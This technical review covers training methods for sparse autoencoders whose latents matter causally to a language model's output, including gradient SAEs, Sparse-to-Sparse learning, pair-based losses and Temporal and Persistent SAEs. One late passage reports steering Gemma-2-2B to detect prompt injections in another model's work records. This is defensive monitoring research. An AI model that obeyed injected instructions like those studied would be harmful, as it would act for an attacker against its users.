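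In three paired runs on GPT-2 small, this loss reduced the differences in prediction by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent without making reconstruction worse. On ordinary text, the SAEs also passed a test showing that their average KL divergence was not meaningfully higher. But they did worse at indirect object identification, and on a Pythia model, probes that used only a few latents did not improve. The method doesn't require running the language model during training. But as the earlier work on probing showed, the model may not use the information that a regression can recover, so preserving that information doesn't make the latents causally relevant.

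### Joint sufficiency and the effect of each latent

End-to-end training does put some pressure on individual latents. If training could choose the latent activations on each token freely, the best choice would satisfy

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)}{\partial z_j}=-\phi$$

for every active latent. A little more of the latent would lower the KL divergence by exactly as much as it raised the sparsity penalty. A latent whose direction had no effect on the output would only add to the penalty, so the best activation for it would be zero. Real encoders only approximate this, but it explains why end-to-end training tends to drop a variable like $x_1$.

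The loss mainly rewards active latents that are jointly sufficient, meaning that together they let the model produce its normal output. The KL divergence depends on the latents only through the sum of their contributions, $\hat{x}$, and training never runs the model with one latent removed. Suppose that two TopK SAEs with $k=2$ each have to reconstruct the activation $(1.2,0,0)$, and that the output is $10x_1+5x_2$. They could do this with different pairs of decoder directions, with each active latent having an activation of 1.

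| | First direction | Second direction | Output with both | Drop after removing the first | Drop after removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| SAE B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The end-to-end loss is the same for both pairs, but the effects of single latents differ. An L1 penalty would discourage both pairs if the latents always occurred together, because one latent along $(1,0,0)$ would need a total activation of only 1.2 instead of 2. But the penalty wouldn't make a latent's effect the same in every context or make it match the texts that activate the latent, because no term in the loss measures either property.

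Researchers therefore have to measure the effects of latents separately. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* tests whether the sparse code preserves the model's output by measuring the KL divergence with the code in place. It then scores the causal importance of latents by how much ablating them raises that divergence.

The choice of baseline for ablating a latent matters especially for pure end-to-end SAEs. Their reconstructions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small had less than a third of the normal length, so a latent's contribution is small compared with the original activation. Subtracting that contribution from the original activation, which keeps the error term, may have little effect even if removing it from the reconstruction would change the output a lot.

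## Training with gradients and with the next layer's latents

Unlike end-to-end training, gradient SAEs keep the ordinary reconstruction loss and use the model's gradients only to choose which latents stay active on each token. Sparse-to-Sparse learning trains one layer's latents to predict the next layer's latents.

### The size of a perturbation and its effect

Olmo and colleagues motivate gradient SAEs with measurements on GPT-2. They perturbed activations in random directions and recorded how much the model's cross-entropy changed. The change correlated only weakly with the length of the perturbation, and it could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. The gradient's first-order estimate correlated more strongly with the change, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. SAE errors tend to be small on this scale, so gradients should help identify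 which errors matter.

Size can be a better guide when the edit removes a latent. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, zeroed active latents of an SAE on Pythia-410M in 303 separate interventions. The latent's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the KL divergence that the ablation caused. Part of the difference may come from the outcome measured, because KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, while cross-entropy depends only on the probability of one token. Picozzi's own estimate did better still, with a correlation of 0.997. It is

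$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the edit and $G$, the Fisher matrix, describes how sensitive the model's whole next-token distribution is to each direction.

Olmo and colleagues found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss changed more steeply along the difference between two real activations than along random directions. If such differences are combinations of features that the model uses, steep directions are a good place to look for features. A preliminary test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that ordinary SAEs already find some steep directions, because zeroing or doubling one of their latents affected the loss of a four-layer model more than comparable perturbations did.

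### How a gradient SAE selects latents

A TopK SAE ranks latents by activation alone. A gradient SAE, or g-SAE, adds a term to the ranking:

$$s_j=z_j+\beta\,z_j\,\lvert d_j\cdot g\rvert.$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's activation before selection, $g$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation $x$, and $\beta$ is a weight. The g-SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The product $z_j\lvert d_j\cdot g\rvert$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were off. Because of the absolute value, a latent can earn a high score by making the prediction worse. (This is not GradSAE, the ranking method that Shu and colleagues use.)

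Suppose that $k=1$, $\beta=10$ and three latents compete for the single place.

| Latent | Activation | Projected gradient, $\lvert d_j\cdot g\rvert$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

A TopK SAE would keep A, but the g-SAE keeps C, the weakest of the three. The score affects only the selection, so C enters the reconstruction with its original activation of 1. This makes the reconstruction worse. If the three decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the SAE's input is exactly the sum of the three contributions, keeping C leaves a squared error of $3^2+2^2=13$, while keeping A would leave $2^2+1^2=5$.

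Selection affects what the SAE learns because unselected latents are set to zero and receive no gradient. With a high $\beta$, training mostly updates latents with a large estimated effect, and the SAE has to reconstruct activations from their directions.

Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000 in their experiments. The average slopes they report along g-SAE decoder directions are only 0.00002 to 0.00003. At those slopes, the gradient term is two to three times as large as the activation, so both still matter. Raising $\beta$ too far worsened reconstruction and the model's predictions.

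The method would not solve the earlier two-variable example, where the SAE has only one latent. With no other latent to select, the reconstruction loss would still make that latent represent $x_1$. Gradient selection can favour $x_2$ only if the SAE already has a latent for $x_2$ that competes with others for selection.

### Results on GPT-2 small

At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and harmed the model's predictions slightly less. They also harmed predictions less in larger versions of GPT-2. g-SAEs had fewer dead latents, defined as latents inactive for five training batches in a row.

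| L0 | Dead latents, g-SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

The end-to-end SAEs had the fewest dead latents, so gradient selection is not the only way to get fewer than TopK. The g-SAEs also had more latents with a near neighbour in the same SAE, and these neighbours pointed in directions where the loss was steeper. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether g-SAEs split concepts more finely as a result. Their human raters found g-SAE latents about as interpretable as TopK latents.

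In a steering experiment, g-SAE latents raised the probability of their associated tokens by more than five times as much, on average, as TopK latents did. The experiment added each latent's decoder direction to activations in arbitrary contexts and measured the probability gained by the tokens which that direction favours most under the logit lens. The strongest latents of the two kinds were about equally strong, and the averages differed because fewer g-SAE latents had no effect on their tokens.

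This test has the same weakness as the output score of Arad and colleagues, because the latent's own decoder direction defines the tokens that count as success. Adding $d_j$ to the residual stream directly adds $W_U^{\top}d_j$ to the logits, apart from normalisation and the response of later layers. The test therefore favours latents that affect the logits directly over those that act through later layers. It also doesn't use the texts that activate the latent, so it can't show that a latent active on French text makes the model write French.

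Gradient selection may favour the same property that the test measures. If we ignore later layers and normalisation and write $\ell_v$ for the amount that $d_j$ adds to the logit of token $v$, the slope of the loss along $d_j$ is

$$d_j\cdot g=\sum_v p_v\,\ell_v-\ell_y,$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $y$ is the token that actually came next. The slope is steep when the direction raises the logit of $y$ much more than it raises the others. Latents that write directly to the next token would then win places more often in training and go on to do well in the test. This could account for some of the fivefold gain, although later layers make up a good part of the model after layer 7.

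Olmo and colleagues also report that g-SAE latents added less probability to all other tokens. This measure presumably counts only increases, because probabilities sum to one and a plain sum of the changes would just be the main result with its sign reversed. In their showcase, steering with a g-SAE latent for "AI" at layer 5 added 0.73 to tokens outside its top ten, compared with 0.90 for the TopK version. If those figures count only increases, most of the probability that moved still went to tokens outside the top ten.

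### Encoding requires the next token

The gradient in the score comes from the model's loss on the true next token, so to encode an activation, a g-SAE needs that token, a forward pass through the remaining layers and a backward pass. When the model is generating text, a g-SAE therefore can't encode the newest position until the model has produced the next token. Researchers can still add a decoder direction, but they can't monitor or clamp latents during generation, at least with the selection rule used in training.

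It also means one activation can have several codes. In the example with three latents, suppose a different next word lowered C's projected gradient from 0.5 to 0.05 and left the others unchanged. C would then score 1.5, and the g-SAE would keep A. The language model's activation is the same in both cases, but the active latent depends on a word that is not in the model's input. Someone who labelled C from its activating texts might therefore think the activation contained information that came from the next word in the training text.

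Picozzi's Fisher matrix does not have this problem, because it averages over the model's own predictions instead of using the actual next word. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) suggests building an SAE's reconstruction objective on this kind of output-based distance, but leaves it to future work.

### Using gradients only during training

Gradients can also shape an SAE without entering its encoder. Anthropic proposed one such loss in April 2024, before g-SAEs:

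$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1+\alpha\sum_j\lvert z_j\,d_j\cdot g\rvert+\gamma\,\lvert(x-\hat{x})\cdot g\rvert.$$

The $\alpha$ term encourages the effects on the loss to come from few latents. By itself, it would favour latents with no effect at all. The $\gamma$ term counteracts this by penalising any estimated effect that the reconstruction leaves out. In the two-variable example, differentiating the output instead of the loss gives $g = (0,10)$. Dropping $x_1$ then adds nothing to the $\gamma$ term, while dropping $x_2$ adds $10\gamma x_2$, so if there were only one latent, a large enough $\gamma$ would make it represent $x_2$. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the latents looked about as good as ordinary ones, but Anthropic did not consider this decisive.

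Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use gradients only between training runs. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they score the latents in its smallest reconstruction by activation times gradient and keep the fewest that account for 90 per cent of the total score. They copy the encoder vectors of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch. They did this seven times on Gemma-2-2B, and 197 latents were kept in both of the last two selections.

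New SAEs kept using these 197 encoder vectors, whereas random vectors in their place became almost inactive during training. This shows that the vectors help with reconstruction, which the loss in each run rewards. The new SAEs improved on several SAEBench tests, including RAVEL, but their interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest sparsity settings. Martin-Linares and Ling note that ablation would measure a latent's importance more directly than their first-order score.

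### Predicting the next layer's latents

Another approach is to train on the relationship between latents at neighbouring points in the model. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output. They add a penalty on the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents, so that each output latent depends on few input latents. This made the links between input and output latents much sparser with only a slight loss in reconstruction. However, the penalty encourages few links rather than strong ones, and an input latent with no effect on the output latents incurs no penalty.

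Sparse-to-Sparse learning, or S2S, requires latents to be informative about what comes next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train an encoder and decoder for every layer. Unlike an SAE, each pair encodes the activation $h^{(t)}$ entering layer $t$ and decodes it into a prediction of the activation leaving that layer, $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$. Training has two phases:

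1. With 64 active latents, every layer learns to predict the next activation, using squared error. The last layer instead learns to match the model's output, using KL divergence.
2. With 32 active latents, the last layer trains on the output again. Training then moves back one layer at a time, and each layer learns to predict the latents of the layer after it, which no longer change.

For every layer but the last, the loss in the second phase is

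$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)}=\big\lVert \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)}\hat{h}^{(t+1)}+b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)}\big)-z^{(t+1)}\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ is the sparse code of the real next activation. An error in $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$ matters only if it changes that code. Suppose the next activation is $(3,4)$ and the next layer has a single latent, which reads the first coordinate. A prediction of $(3,0)$ has a squared error of 16 as an activation but none as a code. A prediction of $(2,4)$ has an error of 1 by either measure.

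The backward order is meant to pass relevance to the output down through the layers, and it seems to matter. On GPT-2 Large, the sentiment-steering score described below was 0.197 with the backward order, 0.174 when the second phase was trained from the first layer to the last, and 0.160 with a random order.

Kaneko and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of the sparse target from that of extra training. Starting from the same first phase on GPT-2 Large, they continued training with 32 latents but kept the next activation as the target. This version predicted the activation slightly better, leaving 13.7 per cent of the variance unexplained compared with 14.2 per cent for S2S. But S2S preserved the output better, with a KL divergence of 0.046 compared with 0.068. The sparse target therefore shifted the error towards parts of the activation that matter less to the output. S2S took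 about 1.5 times as long to train as an SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it took 12.3 hours, compared with 50 for end-to-end training.

### Steering at a matched change in output

A method can appear to steer better because it changes the output more. To rule this out, Kaneko and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each method until the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was 0.05 nats per token. They steered with a weighted combination of latents at every layer. They set the weights from differences in average activation between positive and negative sentences, or between true and false answers.

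The sentiment score is the average shift in the probability a classifier assigns to positive sentiment. The truthfulness score is the gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model | Sentiment: S2S / end-to-end / SAE | Truthfulness: S2S / end-to-end / SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.197 / 0.174 / 0.146 | 0.498 / 0.432 / 0.293 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.152 / 0.158 / 0.115 | 0.308 / 0.283 / 0.186 |
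| Gemma-2-2B | 0.213 / 0.193 / 0.161 | 0.550 / 0.471 / 0.331 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.206 / 0.191 / 0.151 | 0.521 / 0.453 / 0.314 |

Across eight models and both tasks, S2S scored higher than all seven alternatives in 15 of 16 cases, and significantly so in 12. The ranking was the same at KL budgets of 0.01 and 0.10.

The size of the truthfulness gains is puzzling. If accuracy is reported as a fraction, as is usual, a gain of 0.498 means that GPT-2 Large's accuracy rose by nearly 50 percentage points after a small change in its predictions. If the figure is in percentage points, the gain amounts to less than one of the 163 test questions. The ranking of the methods is easier to interpret on sentiment.

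The matched budget also excludes the change in output caused by inserting the sparse code. Running GPT-2 Large through S2S at every layer changed the output by 0.083 nats before any steering, which was more than steering changed it. A comparable method without the sparse target changed the output even more, but a user of S2S who cares about the original model's behaviour still has to accept both changes.

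Steering with many latents at once reveals little about any one of them, so the ablation results are more relevant here. Removing the most active latents, in groups of one to eight, raised the KL divergence by an average of 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the ordinary SAEs. On GPT-2 Large, removing the top S2S latents had 1.52 times the effect of removing other latents in a control matched for activation size. The ratio for end-to-end SAEs was 1.37. These effects are averages over groups and layers, so they don't show that each latent has a predictable effect.

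### Saturated gradients and predictive latents

The gradient can be close to zero for a latent that has a large effect on the output. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.999, and one latent contributes 10 to the difference between their logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to this difference has a magnitude of only 0.001, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the latent is 0.01. Removing it would actually cut the probability to about 0.04 and raise the loss by 3.1. Because the model is already confident, the g-SAE gives this latent almost no extra weight, and on such tokens it selects latents in nearly the same way as a TopK SAE. The Fisher matrix also shrinks when the model is confident, so using it instead would not help.

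Attention causes similar failures. It turns scores into weights that sum to one, and the weights barely change with the scores when one score is far above the rest. *AtP* (2024) reports many components whose effects the gradient missed for this reason. It instead computes the change in the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for later steps. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related problem with two tokens that supply the same information. Lowering the score of one shifts attention to the other, so the gradient for each score is near zero even though the model needs the information.

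The output may also be flat around the activations that the model normally produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes such plateaus, where small changes have little effect. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that a local gradient might then be a poor guide to the effects of larger changes. A curvature term could help, but they know of no efficient way to add one.

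Saturation affects S2S less, because the target latents at the next layer can be strongly active no matter how confident the model is. But a latent can predict the next layer's code without being what the model uses to compute it. Each encoder–decoder pair replaces a layer, and the second-phase loss is computed without running that layer. If the real layer uses only $x_2$, as model B did earlier, a latent that reads $x_1$, which always equals $x_2$, predicts the next layer's code just as well. Steering with that latent can still work, because its decoder writes directly to the next layer's activation.

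Attention between tokens is another difficulty for S2S. Each encoder receives only one token's activation, so it has no access to what the layer will bring in from other tokens. The second phase also gives no direct reward for keeping information that is useful only at later tokens, because every target comes from the same position as the encoded activation. The first phase probably preserves much of this information, and the low output KL suggests that most of it survives.

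## Training on pairs of tokens

After their null results, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE loss that compares what the model does on two tokens from the same sequence. They adapted the idea from research on images, where autoencoders had a similar problem. An autoencoder could rebuild pictures well without its units matching the properties, such as position or colour, that generated them.

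### Why reconstruction cannot identify the factors behind images

Researchers call these properties factors of variation. A code is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its units. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from single images without further assumptions about the model and the data.

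The simplest case has two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. Mix them as follows:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables are also independent and standard normal, and they determine $z_1$ and $z_2$. A process that generates images from the $u$ variables can therefore produce the same images, equally often, as one that uses the $z$ variables. Someone who sees only the images cannot tell which pair generated them, even though a change in $z_1$ changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$. The theorem shows that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of independent factors with a probability density.

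Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and settings such as penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and good models seemed impossible to identify without labels for the true factors.

The theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because it allows factors to combine in any way. An SAE's decoder is linear and its latents are sparse, which rules out many of the alternatives. Older methods can recover the factors if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one factor is normally distributed. That guarantee doesn't cover SAEs either, because an SAE usually has more latents than the activation has entries, so its decoder can't be inverted.

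### Pairs as weak supervision

Two related images contain more information than two unrelated ones. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a camera filming a robot arm. Between two nearby frames, some joints have moved and others have not. The supervision is weak because nobody labels which joints moved.

They proved that knowing how many factors changed in each pair can be enough. Any model of the assumed kind that reproduces the distribution of pairs must then have a disentangled code. The proof requires unlimited data, independent continuous factors, and a smooth, invertible process that turns factors into images. For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one held fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

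Their practical method encodes both images, treats the units whose values differ least between them as unchanged, and replaces each of those units' two values with their average. These units are then identical for both images, so the remaining units must encode the difference. The method estimates the number of changed factors from the data.

Video naturally provides such pairs. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), Klindt, Schott and colleagues measured over 300,000 changes in the outlines of objects between video frames and found that most changes in position and size were small, with occasional large jumps. They proved that, under their assumptions, such sparse changes can be used to identify the true factors, except for their order and signs.

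The mixed variables above show why sparsity helps. If only $z_1$ changes, by 1, the change is (1, 0) in the true factors and about (0.71, 0.71) in the mixed ones. The absolute changes add up to 1 for the true factors and about 1.41 for the mixed ones, so a penalty on absolute changes favours the true factors. The squared changes add up to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squared changes favours neither.

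These theorems are about the factors that generate the data, but a language model may not use every factor it represents. A loss meant to favour causally relevant latents therefore also has to involve the model's later layers.

### The causal regularisation loss

Menon and colleagues treat tokens in the same sequence like related images, on the grounds that they share some underlying factors. Their full loss is

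$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. They decided against simply maximising the effect of an ablation, because this would reward arbitrary changes in the output and weaken the incentive for disentanglement. For each token, the new term instead works like this:

1. Encode the token to get its latent code, $l_1$.
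2. Find the token in the same sequence whose code, $l_2$, is nearest to $l_1$ in Euclidean distance.
3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, with a new draw at every training iteration.
4. Mix the two codes, decode the result and run the rest of the model to get logits.
5. Compare these logits with the same mix of the logits that the two codes produce separately.

If $g$ stands for the decoder followed by the rest of the model, the term is

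$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}}=\mathrm{MSE}\Big(g\big(\lambda l_1+(1-\lambda)l_2\big),\;\lambda g(l_1)+(1-\lambda)g(l_2)\Big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The idea is that moving a token's code part of the way towards another token's code should move the output the same part of the way. Menon and colleagues chose the nearest token to keep the intervention small, so that even slight changes to a code would have an effect.

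Suppose each code is a single number, the two codes are 1 and 3, and $\lambda$ is one half. The mixed code is then 2.

| Output for code $l$ | Output at 1 | Output at 3 | Average of the two outputs | Output at the mixed code | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2l$ | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $l^2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7, whatever the code | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

### What the term rewards

Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the term encourages $g$ to be linear. A constant output also gives a penalty of zero, as the last row of the table shows, so the term does not by itself penalise a latent that has no effect. They do not discuss this consequence.

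In the earlier two-variable example, the output is $10x_2$ and the SAE has room for one latent. The new term is zero whether the SAE keeps $x_1$, which makes the output always 0, or $x_2$, which makes the output linear in the latent. The choice therefore depends only on the reconstruction loss, and the SAE still learns $x_1$. If the output were $x_2^2$ instead, the term would penalise a latent for $x_2$ but not one for $x_1$, which would further favour the variable that doesn't affect the output.

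The term also doesn't directly favour one way of dividing an effect between latents over another. Because the decoder is linear apart from its bias, decoding a mix of two codes gives the same mix of the two reconstructions. For a given set of token pairs, the term therefore depends only on the reconstructions, like the end-to-end loss. It would be the same for the two SAEs in the earlier example that rebuilt an activation from different pairs of directions. With the token pairs fixed, the SAE can lower the term only by changing its reconstructions so that the rest of the model responds to them more linearly, which can conflict with accurate reconstruction.

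Choosing the nearest token also makes the penalty smaller. When the output is the square of the code, using codes of 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.0625, so halving the distance divides the penalty by 16. In a language of sixty words, the nearest code may often belong to the same word or part of speech, in which case the two outputs would be nearly the same anyway.

The link to the vision theorems is therefore loose. Locatello's method forces two images to share some units of the code, and Klindt's favours codes in which few units change, but Menon's term requires neither. It adds information from the model's logits to ordinary SAE training, and uses pairs of tokens to measure how linear the response is.

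### Results on the three languages

On the English grammar, SAEs trained with the new term had several latents for each of three parts of speech. Menon and colleagues used what the grammar allows next to predict the effect of clamping these latents to high values.

| Latents clamped | Predicted effect on the generated text |
|---|---|
| Adjectives | More nouns |
| Verbs | Fewer verbs |
| Adverbs | More conjunctions and adverbs, less of everything else |

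The predicted shifts appeared for all three, whereas clamping the part-of-speech latents of standard SAEs had changed almost nothing. The new term trains only the SAE, so the transformer's second block must already have been able to respond to these directions. This suggests that the earlier null results came from the directions the standard SAEs had learned, or from clamping too few latents at once, and makes it less likely that the transformer doesn't use part-of-speech information.

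However, part of the difference between the new SAE and standard SAEs could come from the size of the intervention. The main text describes clamping one adjective latent, but the additional results come from clamping random sets of 2 to 15 together, which the tests on standard SAEs did not do. A fairer test would clamp the same number of adjective latents in a standard SAE and match the total change to the activation. It would also clamp the same number of unrelated latents in the new SAE, to check that the rise in nouns is specific to adjective latents.

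The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech shifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues take this as a sign that disentangled representations are hard to learn when the underlying variables are correlated, as parts of speech and grammaticality are here. They also compare it with work on larger models in which interventions made the text less coherent.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment clamped the latents on every token of a freely generated sentence. If a high value makes the model act as though the last word was an adjective, the model will write one noun after another, which the grammar does not allow. Even a perfect adjective latent would then produce ungrammatical sentences in this test. Clamping the latent at a single position and checking whether the model writes one noun and then continues correctly would distinguish a precise effect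 from general damage.

The new loss term produced some latents with useful effects but lost others that standard training had produced. On Dyck-2 and Expr, Menon and colleagues found no interpretable latents in SAEs trained with the term, although standard SAEs had several. On English, the term produced no latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, whereas a standard SAE had one for conjunctions.

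### The bias away from attention

Menon and colleagues explain these gaps by the incentive for linearity. Leaving out normalisation, the transformer's second block turns its input $x$ into

$$x+\mathrm{attn}(x)+\mathrm{MLP}\big(x+\mathrm{attn}(x)\big),$$

where attn is the attention module and MLP is the small feed-forward network. Attention uses the softmax function to turn scores into weights, which makes it highly nonlinear. The MLP has only one nonlinear step, and that step is close to linear for large positive inputs. A loss that rewards linear effects should therefore favour latents that act through the MLP.

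The parts of speech fit this account. Adjectives, verbs and adverbs determine what can follow them wherever they appear, so the model can predict what can come next without using earlier words. What can follow a noun or pronoun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, and what can follow a conjunction depends on what it joins. In Dyck-2 and Expr, what can come next also depends on earlier tokens, and Menon and colleagues expect attention to handle this dependence.

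They also tested the account directly. They clamped an adjective latent to its maximum and recorded how each part of the second block changed. Then they applied each change on its own to a normal run and compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified run and the fully clamped run.

| Change applied to the normal run | KL divergence from the normal run | KL divergence from the clamped run |
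|---|---|---|
| Only the $x$ term | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Only the attention term | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
| Only the MLP term | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| MLP term, with the clamp reaching the MLP only through attention | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| MLP term, with the clamp reaching the MLP only directly | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

Changing only the MLP's output reproduced nearly the whole effect, which is good evidence that the latent acts through the MLP. The MLP also reads the output of attention, and the last two rows give the effect of each input separately. By the paper's own definitions, the published figures mean that the clamp had almost no effect when it reached the MLP directly and almost its full effect when it came through attention. Menon and colleagues describe these results as matching their expectations, although they had expected the direct input to carry the effect.

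The labels of these two rows may have been swapped. If they are correct, the latent depends heavily on attention, and the explanation needs to change. That dependence could still fit a preference for linear effects, because attention is only partly nonlinear. While the attention weights stay fixed, the output is a linear map applied to a weighted average of vectors. The loss might then favour latents that change those vectors and disfavour latents that change the weights.

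Either way, the bias would matter in larger models, where many behaviours depend on attention selecting the right earlier token. Menon and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and suggest that overcoming the bias may require something other than an extra loss term.

### Temporal SAEs

The best-known later method that learns from neighbouring tokens is the Temporal SAE. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They count Menon's work among the most relevant to theirs, but their loss has a different purpose. They assume that a text's meaning changes slowly from token to token, while its grammar and word choice change quickly. In a sentence about photosynthesis, for example, a latent for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a latent for plural nouns should switch on only at particular words.

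The method reserves 20 per cent of the latents for slowly changing, high-level information. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these also have to reconstruct the activation by themselves. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$ and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ that of the earlier one. The method adds the contrastive loss

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

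where $s$ is cosine similarity, plus a matching term that starts from the earlier token. The loss is low when a token's code resembles that of its own neighbour more than those of other pairs' tokens.

The comparison with other pairs stops the SAE from giving every token the same code. In a batch of two pairs, identical codes would give a loss of $-\log(1/2)$, or 0.69. If neighbours had a similarity of 1 and unrelated tokens a similarity of 0, the loss would be 0.31. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which uses Temporal SAEs as a baseline, divides the similarities by 0.1 first, which would bring the loss of 0.31 close to zero.

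Unlike Menon's term, this loss is computed without running the layers after the SAE, so it can reward latents for being consistent over time but not for affecting the output.

Most of the tests also measure consistency or tracking. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance in activations, about as much as other SAEs, but probes on its latents were better than probes on theirs at predicting a passage's subject and which passage a token came from. The choice of pairs affected what the latents tracked. In the smaller model, pairing each token with a random recent one instead of its immediate neighbour raised probe accuracy by 0.11 for identifying the passage and lowered it by 0.10 for parts of speech.

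Bhalla and colleagues ran one test of causal effects, in which they steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 latents and had another language model judge whether the text contained the intended concept and was coherent. High-level Temporal latents gave a better trade-off between the two than latents from other SAEs. Those other latents often made the model repeat a word at high steering strengths. This is evidence that the Temporal latents are useful for steering, but not necessarily that the model relies on them more. Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering usually holds a latent active over a whole sequence, which is how training makes these latents behave. An ablation with matched controls would test more directly whether the model needs them.

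### Other ways of learning across tokens

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether Temporal SAEs separate slow and fast information as intended. In their training runs, the high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in how long a signal lasted after a latent became active. On Pythia-160M, the high-level latents changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, scoring 0.18 and 0.11 (lower is smoother), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the opposite, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17. On Gemma-2-2B, both teams found the high-level latents to be smoother.

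Their alternative learns a persistence value $\eta_j$ for each latent, with no pairs and no division fixed in advance. The latent's activation $a_j$ on the current token updates a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\eta_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\eta_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. If a latent has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 afterwards, a persistence of 0.9 gives it a state of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. A persistence of 0.1 gives 9, then 0.9, then 0.09. A latent becomes persistent during training if carrying its state forward improves reconstruction, so this objective does not reward effects on the output either.

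However, Luo and colleagues also tested an intervention. They gave Gemma-2-2B records of another model's work, some of which contained a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material the other model had read), and asked whether an injection had occurred. At the last token of the question, they added or subtracted a steering direction built from the SAE's latents and scaled to 10 per cent of the activation's length. Directions from the most persistent 1 per cent of latents shifted the logits towards "yes" most strongly and consistently, even long after the injection. Directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

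The edits were of equal relative size, which makes this a fairer comparison than many steering tests. But each direction combines latents that a probe had identified as relevant, so the result doesn't show what any single latent does. The result also concerns Gemma's judgement of the record, and Luo and colleagues note that they did not test effects on the actions of the monitored model.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) divide each activation, rather than the latents, into a part that attention predicts from earlier tokens and a new part represented by a sparse code. They found that up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation lay within the space spanned by the previous 500 tokens' activations, although the standard SAE loss treats tokens as independent. On stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event. On sentences such as "The old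 man the boat", it reflected the correct reading, with "man" as the verb. These tests compare codes with the structure of the text and do not change the model's output.

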